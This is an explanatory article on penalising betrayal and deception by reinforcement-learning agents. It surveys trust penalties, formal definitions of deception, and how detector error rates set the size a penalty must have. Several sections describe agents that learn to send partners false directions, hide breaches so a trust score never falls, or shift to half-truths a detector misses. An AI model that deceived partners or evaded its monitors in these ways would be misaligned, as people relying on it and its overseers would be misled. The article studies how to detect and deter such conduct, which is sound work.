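# Reward Penalties for Breaking a Partner's Trust in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning

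## What does it mean for a learning agent to break a partner's trust?

A trust penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward when the agent lets down a partner, either a program or a person, that was relying on it. The method is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, or reward. Researchers study these penalties because an agent tends to learn to treat its partner unfairly, by sending false messages or failing to do its part of a joint task, when doing so raises its score.

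### Learning from reward

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, a description of its surroundings. It takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the basic model, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A partner's past conduct can therefore influence the agent's choices only if the state includes some record of it.

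The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward in the present round and r₁ the reward one round later. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward of 3 in every round for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 if γ is 0.9, but only 3 if γ is 0, because then only the present round counts.

In Q-learning, the agent estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions with high long-run reward more probable. Under either method, a partner's loss changes what the agent learns only if it eventually affects the agent's own reward.

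With several agents, the model becomes a *Markov game*, in which each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on all their actions. This makes learning harder because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. For example, a partner that was honest early in training may not be honest later. Often each agent also sees only part of the state, which makes deception possible. A false message about the location of food can harm a receiver that can't see the food, but not one that can.

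Du and colleagues classify Markov games by how the agents' rewards are related. In cooperative games, all agents share one reward. In competitive games, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Betrayal is mainly a problem in mixed-motive games, which fall between the two. Agents in these games have individual rewards and reasons both to work together and to exploit one another.

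### Why a reward-maximising agent defects

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest mixed-motive game. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is the agent's reward and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

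Game theorists write T for the reward for defecting on a cooperator (here 4), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0).

Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then yields 3p on average, and defecting yields 4p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 3p. Defection is better by exactly 1 for any p, so in a single round the agent's best choice doesn't depend on whether its partner is honest. An agent that learns from single rounds will learn to defect, and so will a partner that learns the same way. Each then earns 1 where it could have earned 3. If only one of them switches to cooperation, its reward drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

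When the game is repeated, defecting can earn an agent less than cooperating. Suppose its partner cooperates until the agent first defects, and always defects after that. Cooperating in every round earns the agent a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). Defecting from the start earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation earns more when γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 0.9, it earns 30, while defection earns 13. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, however, and learning agents may settle on it.

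The calculation also assumes that the partner notices the defection. If the partner cannot tell a defection from bad luck and keeps cooperating, retaliation gives it no protection, and the agent collects 4 in every round, for a discounted total of 40 at the same discount factor.

### Trust, reliance and betrayal

A defection in this game is a betrayal only if the other player expected cooperation. Deciding when an agent has broken trust also requires a definition of trust. *Towards Computational Models for Reinforcement Learning in Human-AI teams* (Frattolillo, Brandizzi et al., 2023) cites a survey that found more than 300 definitions.

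Philosophers agree that trust and trustworthiness are distinct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude of the one who relies, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the one relied upon. A partner may trust an agent that deceives it or distrust an honest one, so measuring how much a partner trusts an agent does not measure how the agent behaves.

A further distinction, between trust and mere reliance, goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her account, trust depends on another's good will, while mere reliance can depend on their habits, fears or interests. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. The same is true of an alarm clock that fails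 to ring. Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Baier observes that after someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers may still count on fear of the new security guards to deter poisoners, though they no longer trust their fellow shoppers. A reward penalty deters breaches in much the same way. If an agent keeps its word only because a breach would reduce its reward, its partner has grounds to rely on it but, on Baier's account, no grounds to trust it.

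That account has critics. We seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will on their part, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. The political theorist Russell Hardin offered an alternative that suits reward-maximising agents better: a trustworthy person looks after the other's interests in order to keep the relationship going. The cooperator in the repeated dilemma, for whom the relationship is worth 30, fits this description well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Hardin's view, an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near as objects of his sexual daydreams. The women don't know this, so his interest in keeping them gives him no reason to respect their interest in not being objectified, and he is reliable without being trustworthy. Self-interest of this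 kind protects the partner only in matters the partner can find out about.

Other philosophers treat trust simply as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. Critics usually object that this view erases the line between trust and reliance, but it is the easiest to simulate, because trust can be a number between 0 and 1. Studying penalties doesn't require good will in a machine. Baier's distinction adds the condition that a partner must be counting on the agent for something in particular. This condition also covers failures without a selfish motive. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he means it, because he goes beyond what the parents entrusted to him.

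A *breach* is an action that lets down a partner who is relying on the agent. A *betrayal* is a breach that benefits the agent at the partner's expense. The babysitter commits a breach but not a betrayal.

Frattolillo and colleagues suggest representing vulnerability in reinforcement learning by giving the trusting party its own reward function, which depends on what the trusted party does. If both agents instead receive identical rewards, neither has a motive to exploit the other, because anything that lowers its partner's reward also lowers its own. Suppose that both players of the prisoner's dilemma receive the sum of the two payoffs, so that each gets 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects, and 2 if both defect. An agent then loses 2 by defecting, whether its partner cooperates or defects. Trust can still suffer under a shared reward, for instance when an agent's mistakes lead its partner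 to stop relying on it.

However, designers cannot always give agents identical rewards. Agents may belong to different owners or serve different people, and even in a team, a shared score has the drawback of not showing which agent's action earned it. When rewards stay separate, agents still have a motive to exploit each other, and designers can either penalize exploitation or find another way to train agents out of it.

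### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Armstrong's *AI learns betrayal and how to avoid it* (2021) treats this question as a research problem in its own right. Armstrong planned to build on XLand, DeepMind's environment for creating many competitive and cooperative games. He would first get agents to cooperate and communicate, then get them to mislead and betray one another, and use the resulting behaviour to define betrayal. Finally, he would train the agents to avoid behaviour that fit the definition.

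Earlier projects instead defined trustworthiness or truthfulness and rewarded it. One reader asked in the comments why betrayal should be the more tractable target, which the post does not explain. A possible answer is that listing forbidden acts is easier for a designer than fully describing good conduct. But an agent forbidden from one act will often find the closest variant that the rule does not cover, a pattern known as the "nearest unblocked strategy". Armstrong hoped for a concept of betrayal broad enough that agents would also avoid borderline cases, and he suggested a penalty that rises continuously as behaviour approaches the boundary.

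Armstrong distinguished *open betrayal*, which the other players recognise, from *hidden betrayal*, which they do not. He thought hidden betrayal the more interesting, because an agent may avoid open betrayal purely to reduce the risk that the others will retaliate or trust it less in future. In the repeated dilemma, an agent that refrains from open defection is choosing 30 over 13, so its restraint shows only that it can maximise reward. An agent that refrains when its partner would never notice accepts 30 when it could have had 40. Armstrong therefore regarded avoiding hidden betrayal as the closest thing in such games to a moral value.

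Once training subtracts reward for hidden betrayals, the agent again has an instrumental reason to avoid them, because the designer's penalty takes the place of the partner's revenge. Good behaviour under the penalty therefore shows only that the penalty works. Testing whether the agent has acquired anything like the value Armstrong described would require cases where neither the partner nor the designer's monitoring would catch a betrayal.

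Armstrong also wanted to make some agents much more powerful and knowledgeable than others, to see whether the stronger agents would still show restraint when the weaker ones could do little in return. He wrote that he did not know what the project would find or whether it would succeed.

The longest comment on the post challenged its method. Armstrong had said he wanted problems that conventional machine-learning researchers would find interesting to solve. The commenter considered an XLand game in which two players compete to move a cube into different zones, and listed three ways to prevent betrayal: change the game's physics, change the players' reward functions, or impair their learning algorithms so that they cannot find the treacherous strategy. The commenter argued that conventional researchers take the game and its rewards as given, so they would see changing either as cheating and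 would find a deliberately impaired algorithm odd. The commenter expected them to call any such solution "trivial, problem-specific, and therefore uninteresting".

The critic then conceded that a more liberal view of the field would allow such changes, and recommended experiments with the first two, for example a reward that favours quick wins and so gives rivals a reason to take turns. The critic also advised checking game theory for existing results before spending months on experiments.

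The objection is weaker than it sounds as a claim about what penalties can do. Subtracting enough reward from an act makes it unattractive, and a designer training one particular system may need only a problem-specific remedy. The objection has more force against Armstrong's larger ambition of finding solutions that would extend to powerful AI systems in unfamiliar situations. A penalty tuned by hand to one toy game gives no reason to expect that it would extend that far. To answer the objection, a project would have to show that a penalty, or the notion of betrayal behind it, also works in games it wasn't designed for.

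### The AI Safety Camp project

A team took up the idea the following year at AI Safety Camp, a programme where applicants work part-time on open problems with mentors. adamShimi (2021) announced a virtual edition for January to May 2022 in *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* and listed Armstrong among the mentors. The team gave its final presentation, *Learning and Penalizing Betrayal* (2022), in June. The team had planned three environments, all much simpler than XLand.

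One project combined a grid-world social dilemma with a choice of partners. Agents with different incentives decided what to signal and whom to work with. The designers counted an agent as betraying its partner when its actions did not match its signal. By June they had postponed development because it was unexpectedly hard, and they hoped to continue over the summer.

Another was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that changed from round to round. Each player knew its own future payoffs but not its opponent's, so the two had to negotiate. In the team's two-round example, players who always cooperate finish with 9 and 10 points. If they agree that player 1 will defect in the first round and player 2 in the second, they finish with 11 and 12. Because the agreement includes some defection, betrayal means defecting more than agreed. For example, after defecting in the first round, player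 1 can defect again in the second. Player 1 then gains 1 point and player 2 loses 6. The team members working on this environment got stuck and moved on to a different question.

The remaining environment, which the team called "observer–gatherer", was in late development. Each agent searches for food in its own small world but can see only the other's, so each depends on the other for directions. Food that an agent's partner fails to eat may appear in the agent's world in a later round, which gives each agent an incentive to send false directions. But a hungry partner sends garbled messages, so an agent that starves its partner loses reliable directions of its own. The team planned to let an agent learn to betray, train a second system to recognise betrayal from records of its play, and build that system's output into the agent's reward. Of the three environments, only this one led to a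 published experiment during 2022. *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) reported that an agent paired with an always truthful partner learned to send it false directions.

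## Which actions should be penalised, and how is each rule written?

To penalise an agent for sending its partner false directions, a designer must write a rule for when a breach has occurred. The simplest penalty replaces the task reward r with r′ = r − bB, where b is the size of the penalty, and B is 1 if the training system records a breach and 0 otherwise. The designer can define B by what the agent does, what it says, what happens to the partner, or how much the partner trusts the agent afterwards. Each definition misses some breaches and penalises some conduct that isn't a breach.

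### Action rules

An action rule lists forbidden acts. For the prisoner's dilemma, the obvious candidate is defecting on a partner who has cooperated:

B = 1 if the agent defects and its partner cooperated in the previous round; otherwise B = 0.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained language-model agents with this rule, using a penalty of 3 and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

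The rule refers to the previous round because the players move at the same time, so the agent cannot see its partner's current move. But a partner's last move only roughly indicates whether it is relying on the agent now. Suppose the partner plays cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, while the agent cooperates twice and then defects twice. In the third round the agent earns 4 by exploiting a cooperating partner, but it receives no penalty until the fourth because the partner defected in the second. If that defection was an accident, the agent has exploited its partner for a round without penalty. The opposite error occurs when both players defect just after the partner has cooperated, because the agent loses b without having exploited anyone. Once both players defect in every round, the rule never applies again.

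In games with a wider range of moves, often no single move amounts to a defection. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a game called Clean Up, in which apples keep growing only if agents spend time cleaning a river, which earns them no direct reward. An agent can skip cleaning for one step without letting the others down, but it does let them down if it never cleans. The designer would therefore have to penalise a pattern of behaviour and decide how long it must last before it counts as a defection.

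### Message rules

A message rule can compare the agent's message m with the fact x it describes, setting B = 1 whenever m ≠ x. If the message announces a plan, the designer can instead set B = 1 whenever m ≠ a, where a is the action that follows. The AI Safety Camp team used the second rule to define betrayal in its grid world. An agent that sincerely announces a plan and later abandons it breaks only the second rule, because its message accurately described its plan at the time.

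Conversation is harder to score than a one-word signal. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces a conversation to a list of facts, each coded 1 if true and 0 if false. It codes the speaker's claim about each fact as 1 or 0, or as a dash if the speaker leaves the fact out. A claim is false if its 1 or 0 differs from the fact's, so an omission never counts as a falsehood. In the paper's experiments, the speaker and the listener are language models. A third model judges each of the speaker's utterances, and the *falsehood count* is the share it finds false.

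Abdulhai and colleagues propose looking at the listener instead. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is

M = (distance at the end − distance at the start) / n,

where n is the number of utterances by the speaker, and the distance is the gap between the listener's beliefs and the truth, added up over all the facts. Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer thinks it equally likely that it has one or not. If a single remark by the seller raises the buyer's estimate to 0.9, the distance grows from 0.5 to 0.9 and M is 0.4. The remark need not be false. "You'll have no trouble parking" might be enough.

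Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 dialogues for deceptiveness to see which measure came closest to ordinary judgement. The ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.61 with the falsehood count. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people judge deception more by its effect on the listener than by the number of false statements.

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as the training signal for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model playing a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. Its misalignment score fell from 0.42 to 0.11, while the standard instruction-tuned version of the model scored 0.49. The task reward also fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.52 to 0.40, though the researchers do not consider this a significant sacrifice. They evaluated the model with the same measure they had trained it on, so it is unclear whether human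 raters would have found it as much improved.

Belief misalignment has its own weakness with omissions. If the buyer arrives 90% sure that there is a garage, and the seller knows there isn't one but never mentions it, the buyer's belief does not change and M is 0. The formal model assumes that the listener treats whatever the speaker states as very probably true and infers nothing from silence.

### Outcome rules

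An outcome rule ignores how the agent acted and charges for the result. To charge for harm, a designer can write

r′ = r − b × max(0, u* − u),

where u is the reward the partner received, and u* is what it would have received if the agent had kept faith. In the prisoner's dilemma, if u* is the reward for mutual cooperation, defecting on a cooperator does a harm of 3 − 0 = 3. A rule of this kind covers ways of doing harm that the designer never thought of. Its weak point is u*, which describes something that did not happen. If the designer instead takes u* to be what the partner could have earned on its own, say 1, then the same defection does a harm of only 1. The formula also charges the agent when its partner does badly for unrelated reasons.

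Comparing the two agents' earnings avoids the hypothetical. Economists have a standard formula for dislike of inequality, due to Fehr and Schmidt, which Hughes and colleagues adapted for learning agents. As Mohamed and colleagues set it out, each agent has a running total e of its rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. With two agents, the agent's reward becomes

r′ = r − α × max(0, e_partner − e_agent) − β × max(0, e_agent − e_partner).

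The β term penalises the agent for being ahead, and the α term penalises it for being behind. Suppose that totals fade by a tenth each round and that α and β are both 0.5. An agent that defects on a cooperator in the first round has a total of 4 against the partner's 0, and loses 2. If both cooperate in the next round, the totals are 6.6 and 3, and the agent loses another 1.8. The penalty continues, shrinking a little each round, even though the agent has not repeated the breach. The partner is penalised too, losing 2 in the first round for being behind by 4. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the α term gives agents a reason to punish others who take more than their share. Only the β term is relevant to penalising a breach. Neither term responds to mutual defection, which leaves the totals equal, and the β term also penalises an agent that happens to find more food than its partner.

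The formula also requires the partner's rewards, and Mohamed and colleagues object that these are rarely available outside simulations. In their method, each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it observes happening to them. In Clean Up, inequality-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents that could see the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow, agents that could see the true rewards produced the most, but nearly all of the extra went to a single agent. The estimates are accurate only if all agents value the same things, because each agent is predicting what it would have earned in its partner's place.

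A running total also counts only past reward, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off even though the apples it made possible are about to grow. Mohamed and colleagues therefore tested a version that adds a forecast of future reward.

### Trust-score rules

A trust-score rule charges for a fall in the partner's trust. If T is the partner's trust in the agent before an interaction, and T′ its trust afterwards, then

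r′ = r − b × max(0, T − T′).

Frattolillo and colleagues argue that any trust score T for learning agents needs at least three inputs: what the trusting party observes, what the other party does, and the immediate reward. Beliefs and messages are optional. They also argue that a score belongs to a particular pair of agents and a particular task, so a partner might trust an agent to find food but not to share it. When the partner is a person, designers often use a Beta distribution, which summarises the person's good and bad experiences with the agent.

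Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, built a trust score into the training of automated cars that merge from a slip road into motorway traffic, alongside simulated human drivers. Each automated car has a trust value for every car near it. The value starts at 0.5 and changes after each interaction:

T′ = (1 − 0.6) × T + 0.6 × δ.

Here δ is 1 if the other car's action helped this car towards its goal, and 0 if it did not. Trust is an exponentially weighted average of these values. The latest has a weight of 0.6, and the weight of each earlier one shrinks by 60% at each step. One unhelpful action lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.2, and a helpful one then raises it to 0.68.

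Pan and colleagues describe the test for δ only in words. The action must contribute to the other car "achieving its goal", but they give no procedure for deciding whether it does. If a driver brakes to avoid debris and closes a gap that another car needed, the driver would presumably score 0, the same as one who closed it on purpose.

Trust affects the reward of the car that does the trusting:

reward = (1 − λ) × own score + λ × neighbours' score.

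A car's own score falls if it drives less than 4 metres behind another car, accelerates jerkily or departs from a speed of 30 metres per second. The neighbours' score is the average of the nearby cars' own scores, weighted by trust. The share of the car's reward that comes from the neighbours' score, λ, is 0 when trust T is 0.4 or less, and (T − 0.4)/0.6 otherwise. With trust at 0.8, that share is two-thirds. One unhelpful action by the neighbour then lowers trust to 0.32 and λ to 0, so the car's reward depends only on its own score. The formula for λ uses trust in one neighbour, and Pan and colleagues do not explain which neighbour to use when several are near.

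The value of 0.4 is also the threshold at which a car switches between cooperative and non-cooperative play. With these settings, the switch depends only on the neighbour's latest action, because any unhelpful action takes trust below 0.4, however high it was before, and any helpful one raises it to at least 0.6. Earlier history affects only how much weight a trusted neighbour receives.

Trust-MARL therefore does not penalise a car for breaking its neighbour's trust. The car suffers only if the neighbour later stops making room for it, much as the defector in the repeated dilemma suffers from its partner's retaliation. To turn the system into a trust-score rule, a designer would have to subtract the fall in trust from the reward of the car that caused it. Agents can also set such penalties for one another, but Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, points out that this requires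 them to trust one another's judgement.

Pan and colleagues tested the system in a traffic simulator, on a 10-kilometre motorway with two lanes. At the highest traffic density, with every car automated, its collision rate was 2.5%, compared with 5.2% for cars following fixed rules, 4% for cars that learned without cooperating, and around 3.2% for a system that modelled trust but did not learn. Compared with the fixed rules, average travel time fell from 780 to 700 seconds, and the ride was about half as jerky. After a sudden drop in the share of automated cars, traffic recovered in 410 seconds, compared with 610 for the next-best system.

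These comparisons do not show how much trust contributed, because the rival systems also differ from Trust-MARL in other ways. Pan and colleagues did run a version without the trust component, but they report the result confusingly. They list a collision-rate "reduction" of 1.5% without trust and 1.2% with it, which would mean that trust made the cars less safe, but in the text they describe 1.2% as the collision rate that remained. They did not test cars that exploit the trust score, and they leave deceptive agents to future work.

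### Five messages under four rules

The four rules are easiest to compare on a single example. An agent can see two sites, north and south, but its partner cannot. The food is in the north. The agent sends a message, and the partner follows it. If the partner finds the food, each eats 3. If it doesn't, the partner eats nothing, and the agent collects what is left and eats 4. The partner cooperated in the previous round, and its trust in the agent is 0.5.

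The action rule subtracts 3 from an agent's reward for sending its partner to a site without food. The message rule subtracts 3 if the agent's message doesn't match the facts. The outcome rule subtracts 1 for each unit of food the partner misses. The trust-score rule uses the trust update from Trust-MARL and subtracts ten times any fall in trust, so that an ordinary lie brings a penalty of 3 under every rule.

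| Message | Partner eats | Action rule | Message rule | Outcome rule | Trust-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True:** "north" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Knowingly false:** "south" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **False through noise:** "south", because a faulty sensor shows food there | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **True, with a vital fact withheld:** "north", but the agent knows that the direct path is flooded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
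| **False but harmless:** "under the northern tree", when the agent knows the food is under the bush beside it | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule penalises the lie and the honest mistake equally, because none of the formulas has a term for what the agent knew. The rules differ on the flooded path and the northern tree. The action and message rules do not penalise withholding the fact about the path, although this leaves the partner as hungry as a lie would. The message rule does penalise the harmless remark about the tree.

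Silence creates a larger problem for the message rule. Suppose the agent may say nothing, in which case its partner picks a site at random. The agent then eats 3 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 3.5, and receives no penalty. Telling the truth yields 3 and lying yields 4 − 3 = 1, so an agent trained under the message rule will learn to stay silent. Under the outcome rule, the agent loses 3 whenever its partner goes hungry, so silence yields only 2 on average and telling the truth becomes the best choice.

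The outcome and trust-score rules agree throughout the table because the partner always notices when it has missed a meal. They differ when a breach is hidden. Suppose the agent eats half of the food before truthfully sending its partner north. The partner finds 1.5 and doesn't know there was more. The message counts as helpful under Trust-MARL's test, so trust rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The outcome rule imposes a penalty of 1.5 if the training system has recorded the original amount. The trust-score rule imposes none, so an agent trained under it can avoid the penalty by hiding its breaches as well as by not committing them.

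### A formal definition of deception

Distinguishing a lie from a mistake requires some account of intent, and philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, some writers count only intentional acts as deception, others count any act that causes or maintains a false belief, and some include saying nothing to correct a person's false belief.

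Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that requires intent but refers only to behaviour, so that it can apply to a machine. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. S intends to cause T's decision if S chose its policy over another in order to bring that decision about. This holds if S would have been content with the other policy had T been certain to make the same decision either way.

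Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game of bluff in which all three conditions hold. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S earns 2 if T does not attack and, separately, 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If T attacks only when S retreats, a weak S earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. T then does not attack, although it would have if it had known that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S does not believe this. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and earn 3, so it bluffs to prevent the attack.

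The definition separates the lie from the mistake among the five messages. The lie meets every condition, but the report from the agent with the faulty sensor fails the third because the agent believes what it reports. The true message is not deception because it causes no false belief. The remark about the tree is not deception either. The partner would have walked north even if it had known about the bush, so by the behavioural test it holds no false belief that matters to its decision.

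The flooded path is harder to classify. The partner acts as though the path were open and would have gone another way had it seen the flood, which the agent knows about. Whether this is deception depends on why the agent didn't mention the flood. The first condition holds if the agent wanted the leftovers, but fails if its messages have room for only one word, because it had no more honest message to send. The designer therefore has to specify which alternative policies were open to the agent before applying the definition.

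Condition 2 does help with another problem, that any message omits countless facts. A rule could penalise withholding a fact only if that fact would have changed the partner's decision. This would cover the flood but not the colour of the bush.

Turning the definition into a penalty takes a lot of computation, because the training system has to work out what both agents would have done in circumstances that never arose. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that does this by checking every possible setting of a game, and tested it on two single-step games with T's policy fixed. They warn that checking every setting might become intractable in larger problems.

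The definition also misses some breaches of trust. An agent deceives nobody if it takes all the food in full view of its partner, or if it makes a sincere promise and later breaks it. Exempting honest mistakes also gives an agent that could recheck a doubtful reading before reporting a reason not to, because when the reading is wrong it eats 4 and receives no penalty. Penalising every false message removes that incentive, since a wrong reading then leaves the agent with 1, but it also penalises errors that no amount of checking would have caught.

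### Agreed changes and duties to two partners

Partners sometimes agree to actions that a rule would otherwise count as breaches. In the AI Safety Camp team's repeated dilemma, both players did better by taking turns to defect. If each turn lasts one round, the action rule penalises nothing after the first round, because each later defection comes right after one by the partner. If each turn lasts two rounds, the rule penalises the second round of every turn, even though both players are keeping to the agreement.

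A message rule can allow for changes of plan by comparing the agent's action with its latest announcement. But the agent could then avoid the penalty by announcing a change after its partner has set off for the agreed site. To prevent this, the rule would have to count a change only if the partner accepted it in time to act on it. The training system would then need to record what each side accepted as well as what it said.

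Duties to two partners can conflict even when every message is true. Suppose the northern site holds a single portion of food worth 3, and two partners each rely on the agent to find them a portion. If the agent sends only one of them north, the other loses 3. If it sends both, they share the food and each loses 1.5. An outcome rule that adds up the losses gives a penalty of 3 in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the designer squares each loss before adding, the penalty is 9 for sending one partner and 4.5 for sending both, and the agent will learn to divide the food. That might be the wrong decision if half a portion is useless to both partners, or if the agent had promised the food to one of them first.

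Motorway merging involves the same conflict. A car that slows down to let another merge helps that car and delays the one behind. If both drivers began with a trust of 0.5, the update in Trust-MARL raises the merging driver's trust to 0.8 and lowers the delayed driver's to 0.2. A rule that penalises falls in trust but ignores rises would penalise the car that gave way.

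## How large must a penalty be, and when can it change behaviour at all?

The penalty b for a recorded breach must be larger than what the agent gains from the breach. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, that gain is 1. The minimum penalty rises when the detector makes mistakes and falls when the partner can retaliate. Some penalties don't change the best policy at any size, because other parts of the same formula cancel them out. The thresholds below are calculated from these payoffs, not taken from experiments.

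### A single round

Suppose the training system sees both moves at the end of a round and subtracts b from any player that defected while the other cooperated. The game then looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − b |
| **Agent defects** | 4 − b, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent earns 3 by cooperating and 4 − b by defecting, so cooperation is the better reply once the penalty b exceeds T − R, which is 1. This threshold does not depend on the partner's loss, which is 3. A penalty equal to that loss is therefore larger than necessary here, but it would be too small in a game where the agent gained 5 from a betrayal and its partner lost 3.

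If the partner defects, the penalty never applies, and the agent earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore remains the best reply to defection. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a *coordination game*, in which each player does best by matching the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the penalty alone does not determine which one the players reach.

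A larger penalty makes cooperation more likely. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating has an expected reward of 3p and defecting has an expected reward of (4 − b)p + (1 − p), where b is the penalty. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 1/b. The agent must therefore believe the chance that its partner will cooperate is above 80% when the penalty is 1.25, above 50% when it is 2, and above one in three when it is 3.

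At the start of training, a partner that acts at random cooperates about half the time, and an agent facing it will lean towards cooperation only if the penalty b is above 2. Game theorists call an equilibrium of a game like this one *risk-dominant* if it is the better bet for a player who thinks the other equally likely to make either choice. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes a known failure in which independent learners with some randomness in their choices settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when another would give everyone a higher reward. A penalty between 1 and 2 makes mutual cooperation possible but leaves mutual defection risk-dominant. The penalty of 3 that Tennant and colleagues used is above both thresholds, although their rule depends on the partner's previous move.

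The penalty works between two learners only if it applies to both. If it applies only to the agent, the partner still earns 1 more by defecting whatever the agent does, so the partner learns to defect, and the agent's best reply is to defect too. A one-sided penalty makes a difference only if something else keeps the partner cooperative, such as when the partner is a person who tends to trust the system or a program designed to cooperate.

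A designer could remove the mutual-defection equilibrium by penalising every defection, including defection on a defector. With b above 1, the agent would earn less than 0 by defecting on a defector, so cooperation would be its best choice whatever the partner did. But others could then exploit the agent at will. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) ran a program that always cooperates against a Q-learning agent, with the same payoffs. The Q-learner learned to defect, and the cooperator earned about 0.1 a round. A program that copied its opponent's last move earned about 2.9 against the same kind of learner. Babes and colleagues included the unconditional cooperator because carelessly added rewards for cooperation can produce that behaviour.

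### Detection errors

The calculation so far assumes that the training system records every breach and nothing else. A real detector catches a breach with some probability q, its hit rate, and reports one that did not happen with probability f, its false-alarm rate. When its partner cooperates, the agent earns on average

- 4 − qb by defecting, and
- 3 − fb by cooperating.

Cooperation gives a higher reward than betrayal only if (q − f)b exceeds T − R, which is 1 here. False alarms reduce the reward for honest behaviour, which brings it closer to the reward for betrayal.

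| Hit rate q | False-alarm rate f | Penalty must exceed | Honest agent's average reward at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | no penalty works | – |

A larger penalty can make up for a detector that misses most breaches, but not for one that flags honest and dishonest agents equally often. Honest mistakes count towards f if the rule penalises them, as the rules for the five messages about food do, even if the detector applies the rule perfectly.

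The hit rate is an average over many kinds of breach, and the agent can choose the kind that the detector misses most often. Suppose a detector catches 90% of outright lies and 20% of half-truths, and raises false alarms 10% of the time. If a designer tests it on equal numbers of lies and half-truths, the hit rate is 0.55. A penalty of 2.5 then looks sufficient, because the expected penalty is higher for a breach than for honesty by (0.55 − 0.10) × 2.5, or about 1.13, which exceeds the gain of 1 from a breach. The penalty does deter lies, for which the difference is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. For half-truths it is only 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, so if a half-truth gains the agent as much as a lie, the agent does best to switch from lies to half-truths. Deterring half-truths would take a penalty above 10. A designer should therefore base b on the hit rate for the breach that is hardest to detect. That rate can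 fall further during training if agents learn what gets past the detector.

### The option of not dealing at all

A very large penalty can be risky when the detector is poor. A false alarm harms no one directly, since the penalty exists only in the training signal, but the agent learns to avoid whatever leads to false alarms. If it can avoid them by not dealing with its partner, it may do that.

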